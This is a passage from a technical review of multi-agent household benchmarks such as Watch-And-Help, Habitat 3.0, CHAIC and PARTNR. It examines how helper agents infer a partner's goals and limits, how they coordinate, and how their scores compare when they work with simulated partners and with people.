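The transport rate has it too. Imagine two of the TDW-MAT planners in separate copies of the same house, each delivering 43% of the targets, and count an object as delivered if either of them delivers it. If both always choose the same objects, the combined rate is 43%, and if they never overlap it is 86%. If their choices are independent, it is 1 − 0.57², or about 68%. The real pair, working in one house, delivered 61%. That figure lies well inside the range that two agents could reach while ignoring each other, so the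 rise from 43% to 61% is not evidence of coordination. (The calculation leaves out blocked doorways and competition for containers, and it treats every episode as equally hard.)

In Habitat 3.0, Puig and colleagues trained one robot with a humanoid that always moved the same object, and the robot learned to always move the other one. With that partner, its relative efficiency was 152%. With ten test partners, most of them new to it, it succeeded almost always or almost never, depending on which object the partner preferred. Its average success rate was about 50%, yet its relative efficiency averaged 110%. A robot trained with more varied partners succeeded in 72% of episodes and averaged 102% relative efficiency. Results varied widely between partners, so the gap in efficiency means little, but the first robot's fixed habit did not hurt its efficiency score.

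A time-based score can fall when an agent does more to make way for its partner. Puig and colleagues removed the small movements that a robot used to step back or turn aside. With its training partners, the robot's success rate then rose from 78% to 86% and its relative efficiency from 119% to 124%, because it no longer spent time making way for the humanoid, but its collision rate also rose, from 12% to 32%.

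### A baseline that never reacts

Another baseline, an agent that never reacts to its partner, would separate extra labour from coordination. It would have the same skills and knowledge of the goal as the tested agent, but would plan as though it were alone. If an object were missing, it would move on to the next one without inferring who took it. Researchers would run it in the same homes with the same partner. If a lone agent took 111 steps, the team with the non-reacting agent 70 and the team with the tested agent 57, then 41 of the saved steps would come from extra labour and 13 from the tested agent's reactions.

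The partner complicates this because it may be the one that adapts. The built-in Alice replans at every step, so she can work around a Bob who ignores her. Measuring all the coordination in a team would also require a run in which neither agent reacts to the other.

None of the benchmark papers includes a baseline partner that is capable but doesn't react to the other agent. *Watch-And-Help* has a Bob who acts at random, so he doesn't react to Alice, but he isn't capable either. He sometimes speeds her up by opening a cabinet so she can see inside, though on average his effect was not statistically significant. The planning-based Bob is capable, but he updates his plan from what he sees. When he knows the true goal, he also uses Alice's plan to avoid duplicating her work, so he differs from the Bob who must infer the goal both in knowing the goal and in using her plan. Zhang and colleagues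 compare lone planners with pairs of planners, but include no pair built to ignore each other. The Habitat robot with the fixed habit comes close, but it still makes way for the humanoid.

Non-reacting agents do appear as partners for the robot under test. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (Szot, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two-robot task that Habitat 3.0 later adapted. Three of its 11 test partners follow a fixed script. One does nothing, and the other two each move one particular object without trying to avoid collisions. They test whether the robot can work with a partner that doesn't adapt. In the house-tidying task, the paper's best robot succeeded in 74% of episodes with trained partners and 47% with scripted ones. The robot under test has always learned to react, so the experiment doesn't show how well a non-reacting robot would have scored.

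Szot and colleagues also report a measure that does not depend on time. They pair the same robot with different partners and record how often it completes each part of the task, such as moving the first object. A robot that adapts will do different parts with different partners. Their own method produced a robot that did this, while an older training method produced one that kept to the same parts. The measure needs no extra baseline, and any benchmark that logs who moved each object could use it.

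## What agents learn by watching each other

Without a message channel, an agent can learn about its partner only from what the partner does and the changes this leaves in the house. If the agent hasn't been given the goal, it has to infer that too. Watch-and-Help tests goal inference separately, in the Watch stage, before the two agents start working together.

### Reading a goal from one demonstration

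Bob receives the recording of Alice as a sequence of states. Each state lists the visible objects, their condition (an open fridge, for example) and their positions relative to each other.

In *Watch-And-Help*, a neural network infers Alice's goal from this sequence. A Transformer, a network that relates every item in a set to every other, condenses the list of objects at each step into a short row of numbers. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, processes these rows in order. The model averages the LSTM's output over the whole recording and feeds the result to 30 classifiers, one for each predicate. The classifier for ON(plate, dinnertable), for example, estimates how many plates, if any, Alice wants on the table.

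Precision is the share of the predicates in Bob's inferred goal that are correct, and recall is the share of Alice's real predicates that he finds. The last two columns of the table convert these scores into rough counts for every 100 real predicates.

| Input to the model | Precision | Recall | Found | Wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording, one activity | 0.85 | 0.96 | 96 | 17 |
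| Last state only, one activity | 0.79 | 0.75 | 75 | 20 |
| Alice's actions, one activity | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99 | 1 |
| Whole recording, mixed activities | 0.68 | 0.64 | 64 | 30 |
| Chance, one activity | 0.08 | 0.09 | 9 | 104 |

The last state alone is a poorer guide to Alice's goal because it doesn't show which objects she moved and which were in place from the start. A list of her actions is almost enough to identify the goal, since each action specifies an object, and those that put something down also specify its destination. Most of Bob's difficulty is therefore in working out what Alice did from the changes in the room.

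Inferring the goal is easy partly because the built-in Alice makes so few mistakes. A real person might carry a cup to the table out of habit, or forget the second plate. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a newer benchmark for monitoring household tasks, points out that existing tests of goal inference use only coherent behaviour. It adds recordings with errors modelled on neuropsychological research, and labels the step where each error begins.

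The model did much worse on goals that mix two activities. *Watch-And-Help* attributes this to overfitting, since each training goal came from a single activity. A network trained this way can learn, for example, that someone who puts plates on the table is not also loading the dishwasher.

Bob can do more harm by inferring a false predicate than by missing a true one. Alice can satisfy a missed predicate herself, but a false one may lead Bob to load the dishwasher with a plate that she needs on the table. Poor inferences probably explain why Alice completed fewer of the mixed tasks with the planning-based helper than alone (88.6% against 95.4%). But *Watch-And-Help* reports no results on mixed tasks for a helper that knew the true goal, so other problems, such as Bob standing in Alice's way, may have contributed.

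Bob also doesn't revise the inferred goal during the Help stage, even if he sees Alice take a wine glass back out of the dishwasher.

### What each agent receives

Once the work begins, what an agent can learn from its partner depends on the agent's sensors. The table also covers two later tests of the same ability: Online Watch-And-Help and the Constrained Human-AI Cooperation (CHAIC) challenge by Du and colleagues.

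| Task | Information about the house | Information about the partner | Privileged part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-and-Help, and C-WAH in its symbolic form | List of objects in the agent's room, except those in closed containers | An entry in the same list | Exact names, states and identities |
| Online Watch-And-Help | Complete state of the apartment | Every action | Everything outside the helper's own view |
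| ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge | Colour and depth images, with objects labelled | No partner | Labels |
| TDW-MAT | Colour and depth images | Whatever the images show | None in the standard version |
| Social navigation | Depth camera on the robot's arm | Whether the humanoid is in view; its distance and heading | Distance and heading through walls |
| Social rearrangement | Depth cameras; starting places and destinations of the objects | Distance and heading | Distance and heading through walls; object coordinates |
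| CHAIC | Colour and depth images | Whatever the images show | None |

The list in Watch-and-Help is a scene graph, a network whose nodes are objects and agents and whose links are relations such as "on" or "inside". *CaPo* (2024), which presents a planning method for cooperating agents, describes the same information in C-WAH as the name, location, status and relationships of each object in the room. Every object keeps one identification number throughout the episode. If Alice sees plate 12 on the counter and later on the table, she can tell that someone has moved it. If she had only camera images and there were two identical plates, she could not be sure.

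C-WAH also has a version that uses camera images instead of the scene graph, and comparing the two shows how much the graph helps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a lone planner averaged 111 steps with the graph and 141 with images, while two planners averaged 75 and 103. If the extra work were only searching and the pair had split it evenly, they would have needed about 15 more steps with images, but they needed 28 more. Perhaps the agents also noticed less of each other's work, though a less even split of the searching would have the same effect.

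The TDW-MAT results show no sign of such an additional loss. Perfect object labels raised a lone planner's transport rate by 7 points, from 0.43 to 0.50, and a pair's by 14 points, from 0.61 to 0.75. We would expect this if better labels helped each agent find objects but did not improve coordination.

### Opened cabinets and moved apples

In Watch-and-Help, information passes between the agents mostly through the state of the house. Alice, the built-in agent, assigns a probability to each place an object might be. At every step she rules out the places where she can see the object is missing. She then picks one arrangement of the hidden objects that fits what remains, and plans as if it were true. She revises only the parts of this guess that her observations contradict.

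Suppose a wine glass is in one of five closed kitchen cabinets. Searching alone, Alice opens three cabinets on average to find it. If Bob opens two at random while she is in the kitchen, she has a 2 in 5 chance of seeing the glass at once. Otherwise three cabinets remain, and she opens two of them on average. Her expected number of openings therefore falls from 3 to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Bob doesn't touch the glass, and he need not know that she wants one.

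This is the main way the random helper in *Watch-And-Help* sometimes saves Alice time, although its average effect was not significant (p = 0.17).

Alice can also learn from an open cabinet if she enters the room after Bob has left, because she can see what is inside open containers. But the built-in planner closes cabinets that contain nothing useful, a rule added to make it behave more like a person at home. The planning-based Bob uses the same planner. If he follows this rule too, Alice can't tell that he has searched a cabinet, and she may open it herself.

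Acts that Alice doesn't see can mislead her. Suppose she notices an apple on the kitchen counter and goes to the bedroom to look for a second one. While she is away, Bob puts the first apple in the fridge. Nothing in the bedroom contradicts her belief that it is still on the counter, so she doesn't revise that belief. If the counter is eight metres away, she walks eight steps back before she discovers her mistake. Bob has still helped by putting the apple where it should be, but her walk back loses part of the time he saved.

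Zhang and colleagues note that the information in an agent's memory can become wrong when its partner moves something out of sight. But when they removed the memory from their language-model agent in C-WAH, it needed almost twice as many steps.

An agent can misread its partner's actions even when it can see them. In one TDW-MAT episode, Alice saw Bob holding a container in one hand and a burger in the other. She concluded that he might not know how to use containers and sent him instructions, when he was already putting the burger into the container. Zhang and colleagues explain that the language model chooses among whole plans and receives no information about the small movements within them, so it could not recognise an action in progress.

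### Removing the robot's sensors

Puig and colleagues measured how much each source of information about the partner contributes to performance. For social navigation, they trained robots with different combinations of sensors and tested them in unfamiliar homes, with each robot starting at least five metres from the humanoid.

| Sensors | Finding success | Path-weighted success | Following rate | Collision rate |
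|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| No distance and heading | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| No humanoid detector | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| No depth camera | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Colour camera instead of depth camera | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The humanoid's distance and heading matter most for finding it. Without them, the robots learned to wander through the home or turn on the spot until the detector registered a person. They still found the humanoid in about three-quarters of the episodes, but took much longer and often lost it when it entered another room. Their collision rate was slightly lower than with all sensors, probably because they spent less time close enough to collide.

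The detector becomes useful once the robot is near the humanoid. The distance reading ignores walls, so a humanoid two metres away could be in the same room or behind a wall. The detector can tell these cases apart because it responds only when the humanoid is in view. Without the detector, the following rate fell by 7 points and the collision rate rose by 13.

The robot uses its depth camera to detect where it has room to move. Removing the camera caused the most collisions and, because a collision ends the episode, the lowest following rate. An ordinary colour camera made up for most of the loss.

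In social rearrangement, knowing where the partner is makes much less difference. Puig and colleagues removed the partner's distance and heading from the inputs of a robot trained with three kinds of partner. Its success rate fell from 77.8% to 76.5% with those partners, and from 71.8% to 68.7% with the ten test partners, most of them new to it. Its collision rate rose from 0.12 to 0.18 with the training partners and from 0.17 to 0.22 with the test partners. Puig and colleagues conclude that the information is useful for collaboration "though not essential".

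The evidence for even this modest benefit is weak. Relative efficiency with the training partners fell from 119% to 109% when the robot wasn't given its partner's distance and heading. But it fell almost as far, to 110%, when the robot had a colour camera instead of a depth camera, a change that Puig and colleagues say did not reduce performance. With the test partners, the differences in success and efficiency are well within the variation they report.

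The effect may be small partly because the robot only has to work out which of two objects the humanoid is going for. The simulator also stops the robot's current command whenever it comes within 1.5 metres of the humanoid, and the robot must then choose again. The experiment probably left this feature in place, so the robot could still infer from an interruption on the way to an object that the humanoid was nearby and might want the same one. Puig and colleagues report that robots sometimes switched to the second object when interrupted.

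### Inferring the goal during the work

In Online Watch-And-Help, the helper must infer the main agent's goal while helping, with no recording to study beforehand. The possible goals come from five kinds of chore and differ in which objects the main agent needs, how many, and where they should go. *NOPA*'s counts for the five kinds add up to 661 possible goals.

*NOPA* keeps 20 guesses about the main agent's goal at a time. A neural network proposes them by comparing the apartment's current state with its starting state. For each guess, a planner predicts what the main agent would do over the next 15 steps if that were its goal. When the main agent does something that a prediction does not include, the method discards that guess. It draws 20 new guesses when none are left or the 15 steps are over.

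The method then looks for a way to help that is worthwhile under many of the remaining guesses. Leaving aside a penalty for disturbing the apartment, the value of a possible contribution is

value = p × max(M − H, 0) − H

where p is the share of guesses in which the contribution is useful, M is the number of steps the main agent would need to make it and H is the number the helper would need.

Suppose all 20 guesses involve a plate, but its destination is the kitchen table in half of them and the coffee table in the other half. The main agent would need 30 steps to get the plate to the kitchen table and the helper would need 8, so the value of the helper taking it there is 0.5 × (30 − 8) − 8 = 3. Handing the plate to the main agent is useful under every guess. If the main agent would need 16 steps to fetch it and the helper needs 5 to hand it over, the value is (16 − 5) − 5 = 6, so the helper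 hands it over. If the helper were certain about the kitchen table, it would take the plate there instead, because the value would be (30 − 8) − 8 = 14.

*NOPA* describes one episode in which the goal was to set the kitchen table for three. At step 2, the main agent was walking towards the dishwasher, and the method discarded guesses about nearby food outside the dishwasher. At step 8, the main agent took a fork, which made it very likely that the goal was to set a table. The helper, which had been waiting, set off to get a plate on the next step. At step 10, the main agent headed for the kitchen table, which indicated to the helper where the plate should go. Later actions showed that the table was for three.

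Over 100 test episodes in two unfamiliar apartments, this method gave a greater speedup than any other helper that was not told the goal. One of those helpers always acted on the single most probable goal. Another did not infer the goal but chose actions that would help with as many goals as possible, and it achieved only a low speedup. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 1.29. The method also puts back objects that turn out to be unnecessary. Without this feature, the helper made 11.2% more needless changes to the apartment.

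Both agents in *NOPA* always see the complete state of the apartment, so neither has to search and no object can move unseen. This makes goal inference easier to study but excludes the false beliefs that arise in Watch-and-Help. *NOPA* names partial observation as a next step. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer mental states without labelled examples, uses the same benchmark and helping planner but lists partial observation among the difficulties. Speedups from the two papers may therefore not be comparable.

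Few tests still require an agent to infer and act at the same time. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* names the lack of such interactive evaluation as a weakness of current image and video benchmarks. *WatchAct* (2026) has 3,000 items, each pairing a video of a real person with a robot task in a simulator. Some require the robot to infer an unstated goal from a gesture or an ambiguous reference. The videos are much closer to real behaviour than Alice's recordings, but the robot watches before it acts, as in the Watch stage.

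### Inferring what a partner cannot do

CHAIC hides the partner's goal and physical limits from the helper. The benchmark is built on ThreeDWorld and has eight tasks, each with 12 test episodes. One partner is a child 1.2 metres tall who can reach up to 1.5 metres. Another uses a wheelchair, can't reach below 25 centimetres and can't get past obstacles such as a couch. A third is pushing a bicycle and looking after a child, and a fourth has a sixth of the normal strength.

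A helper learns a partner's limits mainly from the partner's failed attempts. When an object is beyond the partner's reach or strength, the chance of success is exp(−δ/α)/β, where δ is the amount by which the object exceeds the limit and α and β are constants. Each time δ grows by α, the chance falls to about 37% of its previous value. For example, a child who tries to take a vase from a high shelf will usually fail, and a watching helper can see the failure.

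The best helper that Du and colleagues built from a language model uses a separate network to recognise the partner's actions in short video clips. The network distinguishes six cases, including a successful and a failed attempt to pick something up. The helper assumes the action involved the object nearest to the partner and adds the action to a written record that GPT-4 uses to choose the next plan.

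The table shows five of the tasks. The informed helper knows the true goal and receives perfect object labels. Inference accuracy is the share of the objects the helper delivered that the partner wanted.

| Task | Transport rate, partner alone | With language-model helper | With informed helper | Inference accuracy, language model | Inference accuracy, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner without limits | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
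| High destination, child | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Low objects, wheelchair | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Obstacles, wheelchair | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Shopping, bicycle | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

In all the indoor tasks, more than half of what the language-model helper delivered was unwanted. With a partner who had no limits, its accuracy was 0.25, barely above the 0.24 of a helper that chose its plans at random. The helper did much better at shopping, but the instructions for that task tell the model that the partner wants things of one kind, so after seeing the partner pick up an apple, it can collect fruit.

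The action-recognition network may be part of the problem, even though it classified 86% of its validation clips correctly. Those clips came from an agent that only followed the partner, and Du and colleagues had removed clips in which the partner was mostly hidden. A working helper often sees only part of an action, or sees it from far away. Du and colleagues also found that the language model was poor at deciding when to watch and when to work.

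Following a partner from room to room takes time that the helper could spend carrying objects, much as sending messages takes time in C-WAH. Another helper in the study, which used GPT-4o directly on camera images, often kept following its partner because it could not work out its partner's goal, and it sometimes blocked the way. In the task with the high destination, the pair delivered 26% of the objects, compared with 28% when the child worked alone.

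The scores are a weaker measure of whether a helper understood the partner's limits. Inference accuracy measures only how well the helper inferred the goal. In the obstacle task, a helper that understood the problem would clear a path for the wheelchair, but the language-model helpers often ignored the obstacles and carried objects themselves. This still raised the transport rate from 0.07 to 0.42. A helper with fixed rules, which picked up objects without trying to infer the goal, reached 0.44, although only 17% of what it delivered was wanted.

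*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) argues that CHAIC and similar work describe a partner's abilities mainly in terms of whole tasks and actions, such as whether it can reach a shelf. In its own approach, an agent watches recordings of earlier work to infer lasting limits on how a robot partner can move. Bob in Watch-and-Help also studies a recording first, but the goal he infers is useful only for the chore he has just watched, whereas a stiff joint would affect the partner in every task.

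### What watching cannot convey

Watching is least informative about rooms that only the partner has visited. Suppose Bob has searched every cabinet in the bedroom, found no wine glass and closed them all. When he meets Alice in the hall, she can see that his hands are empty, but she can't tell whether he searched the bedroom or only walked through it. An unsuccessful search often leaves nothing to see, yet in a large house its result may be the most useful thing one agent could tell the other.

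An agent also can't see its partner's plan until the partner acts on it. If Alice and Bob start in the kitchen and both know that they need two plates and a glass, neither can tell what the other will do. They may both go for the nearest plate, and one of them will have to turn back. In the *NOPA* episode, the helper lost eight steps before it could do anything useful. An agent can avoid such delays if it predicts its partner correctly, and one planner in Watch-and-Help avoids them by reading Alice's plan directly. But an agent that can only observe Bob can't tell that he intends to fetch the glass after the plates, unless his earlier actions make that likely.

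Even an action in full view can have several explanations. Suppose a partner walks up to a shelf, looks at a box and leaves without it. The box may be too high or not part of the goal, or the partner may be leaving it for the helper or fetching a container first. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the helper could waste a long trip by guessing wrong. Watching longer sometimes settles the question. If the partner tries for the box and fails, it probably wants the box. But in ThreeDWorld even an able-bodied agent can fail to grasp an object because of an awkward angle, so the helper would have to see several failures before it could be confident that the partner needs help with high shelves.

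## The partners: planners, trained policies and people

A helper's score also depends on its partner. The Habitat robot that always moved the same object did well or badly depending on which object its partner preferred. In these benchmarks the partner can be a planning program, a trained network or a real person, and each exposes different faults in the agent under test.

### How Alice plans

Alice, the main agent in Watch-and-Help, combines her belief about where objects are with two planners, one for subgoals and one for actions. Suppose she wants two plates on the dinner table, which is object 31, and currently guesses that plates 12 and 52 are in the kitchen. Her subgoals are ON(12, 31) and ON(52, 31).

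The upper planner chooses the order of the subgoals by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences, partly at random, and spends more trials on the ones that have gone well so far. The lower planner uses regression planning, which works backwards from a subgoal. To put plate 12 on the table, Alice must be at the table holding the plate. To hold it she must grab it, and to grab it she must be near it. The planner stops when it reaches an action she can take now, such as walking towards the kitchen counter.

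Alice takes that one action and then replans, which takes 0.05 seconds on average according to *Watch-And-Help*. If she sees that Bob has already put plate 12 on the table, she drops that subgoal and goes for the other plate. Adapting to Bob's changes makes her a forgiving partner, but her planner contains no model of his goal.

Eight people rated how human Alice's behaviour looked. Each watched 15 recordings, some with a person controlling her and some with the planner. They gave the planner 3.38 out of 5 on average and the people 3.72, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The test was small, averaging two ratings per recording, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Some raters noticed that the planner looked for objects in unlikely places and walked back and forth between rooms more than people did.

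### Four helpers, and one with the wrong goal

*Watch-And-Help* compares four versions of Bob. Three of them, like Alice, have one part that chooses a subgoal and another that chooses the actions.

| Helper | Chooses the subgoal | Chooses the actions | Effect on Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Tree search | Regression planning | Effective help |
| Hybrid | Trained network | Regression planning | Effective help |
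| Learned | Trained network | Trained network | No better than the random helper |
| Random | None | Random choice | No significant effect |

The hybrid and the learned helper use the same network to choose subgoals, so the learned helper's failure must come from its lower level. It usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place. The lower-level network was trained alone, on 100,000 episodes of grabbing objects and 26,000 of putting them down. Choosing a sensible subgoal is evidently easier to learn here than carrying it out.

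The subgoal network first trained alone and then alongside Alice. During joint training, it gained 2 points whenever either agent satisfied a predicate and lost 0.1 points per step. The tests use new apartments and new goals but keep Alice as the partner, so the hybrid's results don't show whether it could help someone who works differently.

Another experiment gave the planning-based Bob a randomly chosen goal. He was as skilled as before but often undid Alice's work. Their goals conflicted in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% of those where she was putting away groceries or preparing a meal. This may be because the goals involve many of the same objects. All seven foods and drinks on the grocery list are also on the meal list, and five of them are on the reading list as well, each time with a different destination. Plates, forks and glasses can go only to the dinner table or the dishwasher.

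In one such conflict, Alice wanted a wine glass on the dinner table and Bob wanted it in the dishwasher. Each kept moving it back until time ran out. Bob was following the wrong goal, but Alice's planner was also at fault because it never left the glass to work on something else. The experiment therefore measures how much harm a mistaken helper does to a partner that can't recognise the mistake.

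### Training a robot for partners it has not met

A network trained with one partner can come to depend on that partner's habits. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner the agent never met in training. Szot and colleagues designed the original social rearrangement task to study this. In the task, two robots set a table, tidy a house or put away groceries.

The usual approach is to train a population of partners first, then train the robot to work with all of them. This helps only if the partners behave differently. Szot and colleagues found that networks with different random starting values still learned similar habits. When setting the table, for example, most reached for the bowl. A robot trained with such partners learns to take the fruit, so it is of little use to a partner who also prefers the fruit.

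Their own method, Behavior Diversity Play, uses one network that receives a label from 1 to 8 and learns a different behaviour for each. A second network, the discriminator, receives a record of what the agent did and estimates which label it had. Training maximises

task reward + α × diversity

where α sets the weight of the second term. The diversity term increases when the discriminator can identify the label, so the eight behaviours have to be distinguishable. It also rewards varied choices of action. The final robot then trains with all eight.

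The table compares this method with standard population training, which relies on random starting values. The efficiency gain is relative to one robot working alone.

| Task | Success with new partners, standard | Success with new partners, diverse | Efficiency gain, standard | Efficiency gain, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 30% | 46% | −13% | +19% |
| Tidy the house | 57% | 67% | +24% | +32% |
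| Put away groceries | 56% | 76% | +21% | +44% |

The robot from standard training made setting the table slower than if one robot had done it alone. Without the discriminator, success at this task rose slightly with the training partners, from 75% to 77%, but fell from 46% to 23% with new partners, a drop that a test with only familiar partners would have missed.

The partners' own skill also affects these scores. In the house-tidying task, the robot trained with the standard method succeeded in 36% of episodes with its training partners and 57% with new ones. Better coordination can't explain the increase, because the robot had never worked with the new partners. Szot and colleagues explain a similar result for another method by noting that some of the test partners were better at the task than the training partners.

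### Ten partners and two objects

For the Habitat 3.0 version of this task, Puig and colleagues compared six training populations. Four consist of scripted humanoids (Plan-Pop 1 to 4) and two of humanoids that learned together with the robot. They tested every robot with the same ten partners. The last column gives the reported variation around the test average.

| Robot | Training partners | Success, training partners | Success, test partners | Variation |
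|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-Single | One learned humanoid | 98.5% | 50.9% | ±39.6 |
| Plan-Pop 1 | One script that always moves the same object | 91.2% | 50.4% | ±39.0 |
| Plan-Pop 2 | Two scripts, one for each object | 66.9% | 70.2% | ±7.0 |
| Plan-Pop 3 | The same two, and one that moves both objects | 77.8% | 71.8% | ±7.4 |
| Plan-Pop 4 | The same three, and one that stands still | 72.4% | 71.3% | ±6.5 |
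| Learn-Pop | Eight learned humanoids with random starting values | 92.2% | 48.5% | ±35.5 |

The ten test partners explain why three of the averages are so close to 50%. Six are learned humanoids, which mostly concentrate on one of the two objects. Of the four scripted partners, one moves object A, one moves object B, one moves both and one stands still. A robot that always moves object A succeeds with the script that moves object B and the one that moves both, and fails with the other two. If the learned humanoids are evenly divided between the objects, the robot also succeeds with three of those six, for a total of five partners out of ten.

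Learn-Single behaves similarly. While training together, the robot and its humanoid settle on who takes which object, and the robot then keeps to that division with every partner. Puig and colleagues trained it three times from different starting values, and the three robots did not all settle on the same object. For many test partners, only one or two of the three robots had learned a division that suited the partner, so success rates were around 33% or 66%. Learn-Pop trained with eight partners but did no better, because the partners' random starting values again produced too little variety.

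With Plan-Pop 2, the robot can no longer rely on doing the same half of the task each time. It has to find out which object its partner is taking, which makes training harder and explains its lower success with familiar partners. With the test partners, however, its success rate is about 20 points higher than Learn-Single's and varies far less. Adding a partner that moves both objects and one that moves neither made hardly any further difference. Puig and colleagues suggest varying the partners in other ways, such as how fast the humanoid moves.

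Puig and colleagues drew the test partners from the training populations and estimate that each robot had already trained with about a third of them. Judging by the paper's descriptions, the share varied, since Plan-Pop 1 trained with only one of the four scripts and Plan-Pop 4 with all of them. This overlap probably didn't raise Plan-Pop 4's result by much. If the robot succeeded in 72.4% of episodes with its four familiar partners, as it did in training, it must have averaged 70.6% with the other six to reach 71.3% overall.

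The test measures one kind of adaptability, the robot's ability to take whichever object its partner leaves. The partners don't change their preferences when the robot gets in the way, so only the robot has to adapt.

### People work around the agent's mistakes

In a human-in-the-loop test, a real person controls one of the bodies. *Watch-And-Help* describes two such experiments on the same 30 tasks. In the first, six people did the tasks alone, choosing objects and actions from menus. They were slightly faster than the planner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

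In the second, 12 people played Alice in 90 trials with one of three helpers: the planner, the hybrid or the planner with a random goal. They knew the goal but could not message the helper, unlike participants in a later study by Zhang and colleagues. After each trial they rated how well the helper knew the goal, how helpful it was and how much they would trust it. The three helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the built-in Alice, and the ratings agreed with the scores.

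The random-goal helper, however, earned a significantly higher reward with people than with Alice (p = 0.03). In the dispute over the wine glass, the person left the glass in the dishwasher until everything else was on the table. Moving the glass last ended the episode, so Bob could not take it away again. Bob still had the wrong goal, and the higher score came entirely from the person's change of plan.

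*Watch-And-Help* found no significant difference between people and Alice for the other two helpers and concludes that testing with Alice is generally comparable to testing with people. The evidence is limited, because each comparison rests on 30 tasks and the result for the planning-based helper was not far from significance (p = 0.1). The test statistics have the same sign for all three helpers, which suggests that the teams with people scored somewhat higher in each comparison.

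The effect is much larger in Habitat 3.0, which tested two robots, Learn-Single and Plan-Pop 3, with 30 people. Each person did ten episodes with each robot and ten alone. Learn-Single had failed in about half of its episodes with the ten simulated partners, but it succeeded in every episode with people.

| Measure | Learn-Single, simulated partners | Plan-Pop 3, simulated partners | Learn-Single, people | Plan-Pop 3, people |
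|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative efficiency | 106% | 102% | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects moved by the robot | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Collision rate | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

People worked out which object the robot was going for and took the other one, or stepped aside to let it pass. A robot's fixed habit does little harm when its partner adapts like this, and may even help by making the robot easy to predict. Each robot saved people a statistically significant number of steps, but the 78-step difference between the two robots was not significant (p = 0.053), so the trial doesn't establish that Learn-Single is the better partner.

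The two robots ranked in the same order on relative efficiency with people as with simulated partners, which Puig and colleagues take as a sign that automated tests can indicate how robots will rank. But two robots would rank in the same order half the time by chance, and the difference in efficiency between them isn't reliable in either test. Plan-Pop 3's 21-point lead in success rate, the clearest result of the automated test, disappeared with people. Puig and colleagues conclude that their simulated partners don't capture how people and robots interact.

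### PARTNR and the cost of a slow partner

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark built on Habitat 3.0, with 100,000 tasks described in ordinary language. In one task, the agents must take the candles off the dining table before bringing the plates. In another, they must wash the dishes and then put them on shelves. The robot cannot wash anything, so it has to leave the washing to the humanoid.

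A language model wrote the tasks, and the simulator rejected those that were impossible in a particular house. Annotators corrected 1,000 of the remaining tasks, which the model then adapted to other houses and objects. The model also wrote a short program for each task to check whether it was completed, including in the right order where one was required. Chang and colleagues estimate that about 83% of the automatically generated tasks have both a correct instruction and a correct check. People reviewed all the validation and test tasks.

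In the main experiments, the language model Llama 3.1 70B controlled both the robot and the simulated human. The model received a text description of the house and the objects found so far, wrote down its reasoning and chose an action, then repeated these steps using the result. "Perfect" in the table means the simulator carried out the action or identified the objects without error, but the agents still had to search for the objects.

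| Control | Robot's skills | Recognition of objects | Success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | Perfect | Perfect | 73% | 2,519 |
| One model for both bodies | Perfect | Perfect | 74% | 2,298 |
| A separate model for each body | Perfect | Perfect | 73% | 3,295 |
| A separate model for each body | Learned | Perfect | 57% | 6,495 |
| A separate model for each body | Learned | From camera images | 30% | 12,491 |

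People solved 93% of the tasks and the model solved 30%. This often-quoted gap is a poor measure of cooperation, because 43 of the 63 points are due to learned skills and errors in recognising objects. The effect of coordination is clearer in the number of steps. Two separately controlled agents took 31% more steps than one agent, often because they repeated each other's work or moved objects irrelevant to the task. When one model controlled both bodies, the second body reduced the number of steps.

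Chang and colleagues also tested 129 people, who worked alone, in pairs or with a robot controlled by a language model. In the pairs, one person controlled the humanoid and the other controlled the robot.

| Team | Success | Steps | Share of subtasks done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | None |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
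| Person and a smaller, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

Compared with one person working alone, adding a second person cut the number of steps by 22%, while adding the larger model increased it by 40% and the smaller one by 13%. Success rates barely changed because people corrected the models' mistakes. When Llama 3.1 70B worked with another copy of itself, it succeeded in 73% of tasks and the robot did about 60% of the subtasks. With a person, the robot did 16% of the subtasks, so the 91% success rate was mostly due to the person.

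Chang and colleagues blame poor coordination for the lost time. Duplicated work is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 12% to 13% of the actions in the mixed teams were unnecessary, compared with 15% for two people. Slow responses probably matter too, since people finished about 800 steps sooner with the smaller model, which runs 8.6 times faster than the larger one. This effect would not show up with a simulated partner that waits for the robot.

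### Results on PARTNR since 2024

Newer models have raised the success rate, though more through better planning than better cooperation. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) used text descriptions and left out motor control. When each body had its own model and the objects still had to be found, OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded in 77% of tasks and GPT-4o in 73%. They needed 4,977 and 5,375 steps respectively, far more than the 3,295 Llama 3.1 70B needed in 2024.

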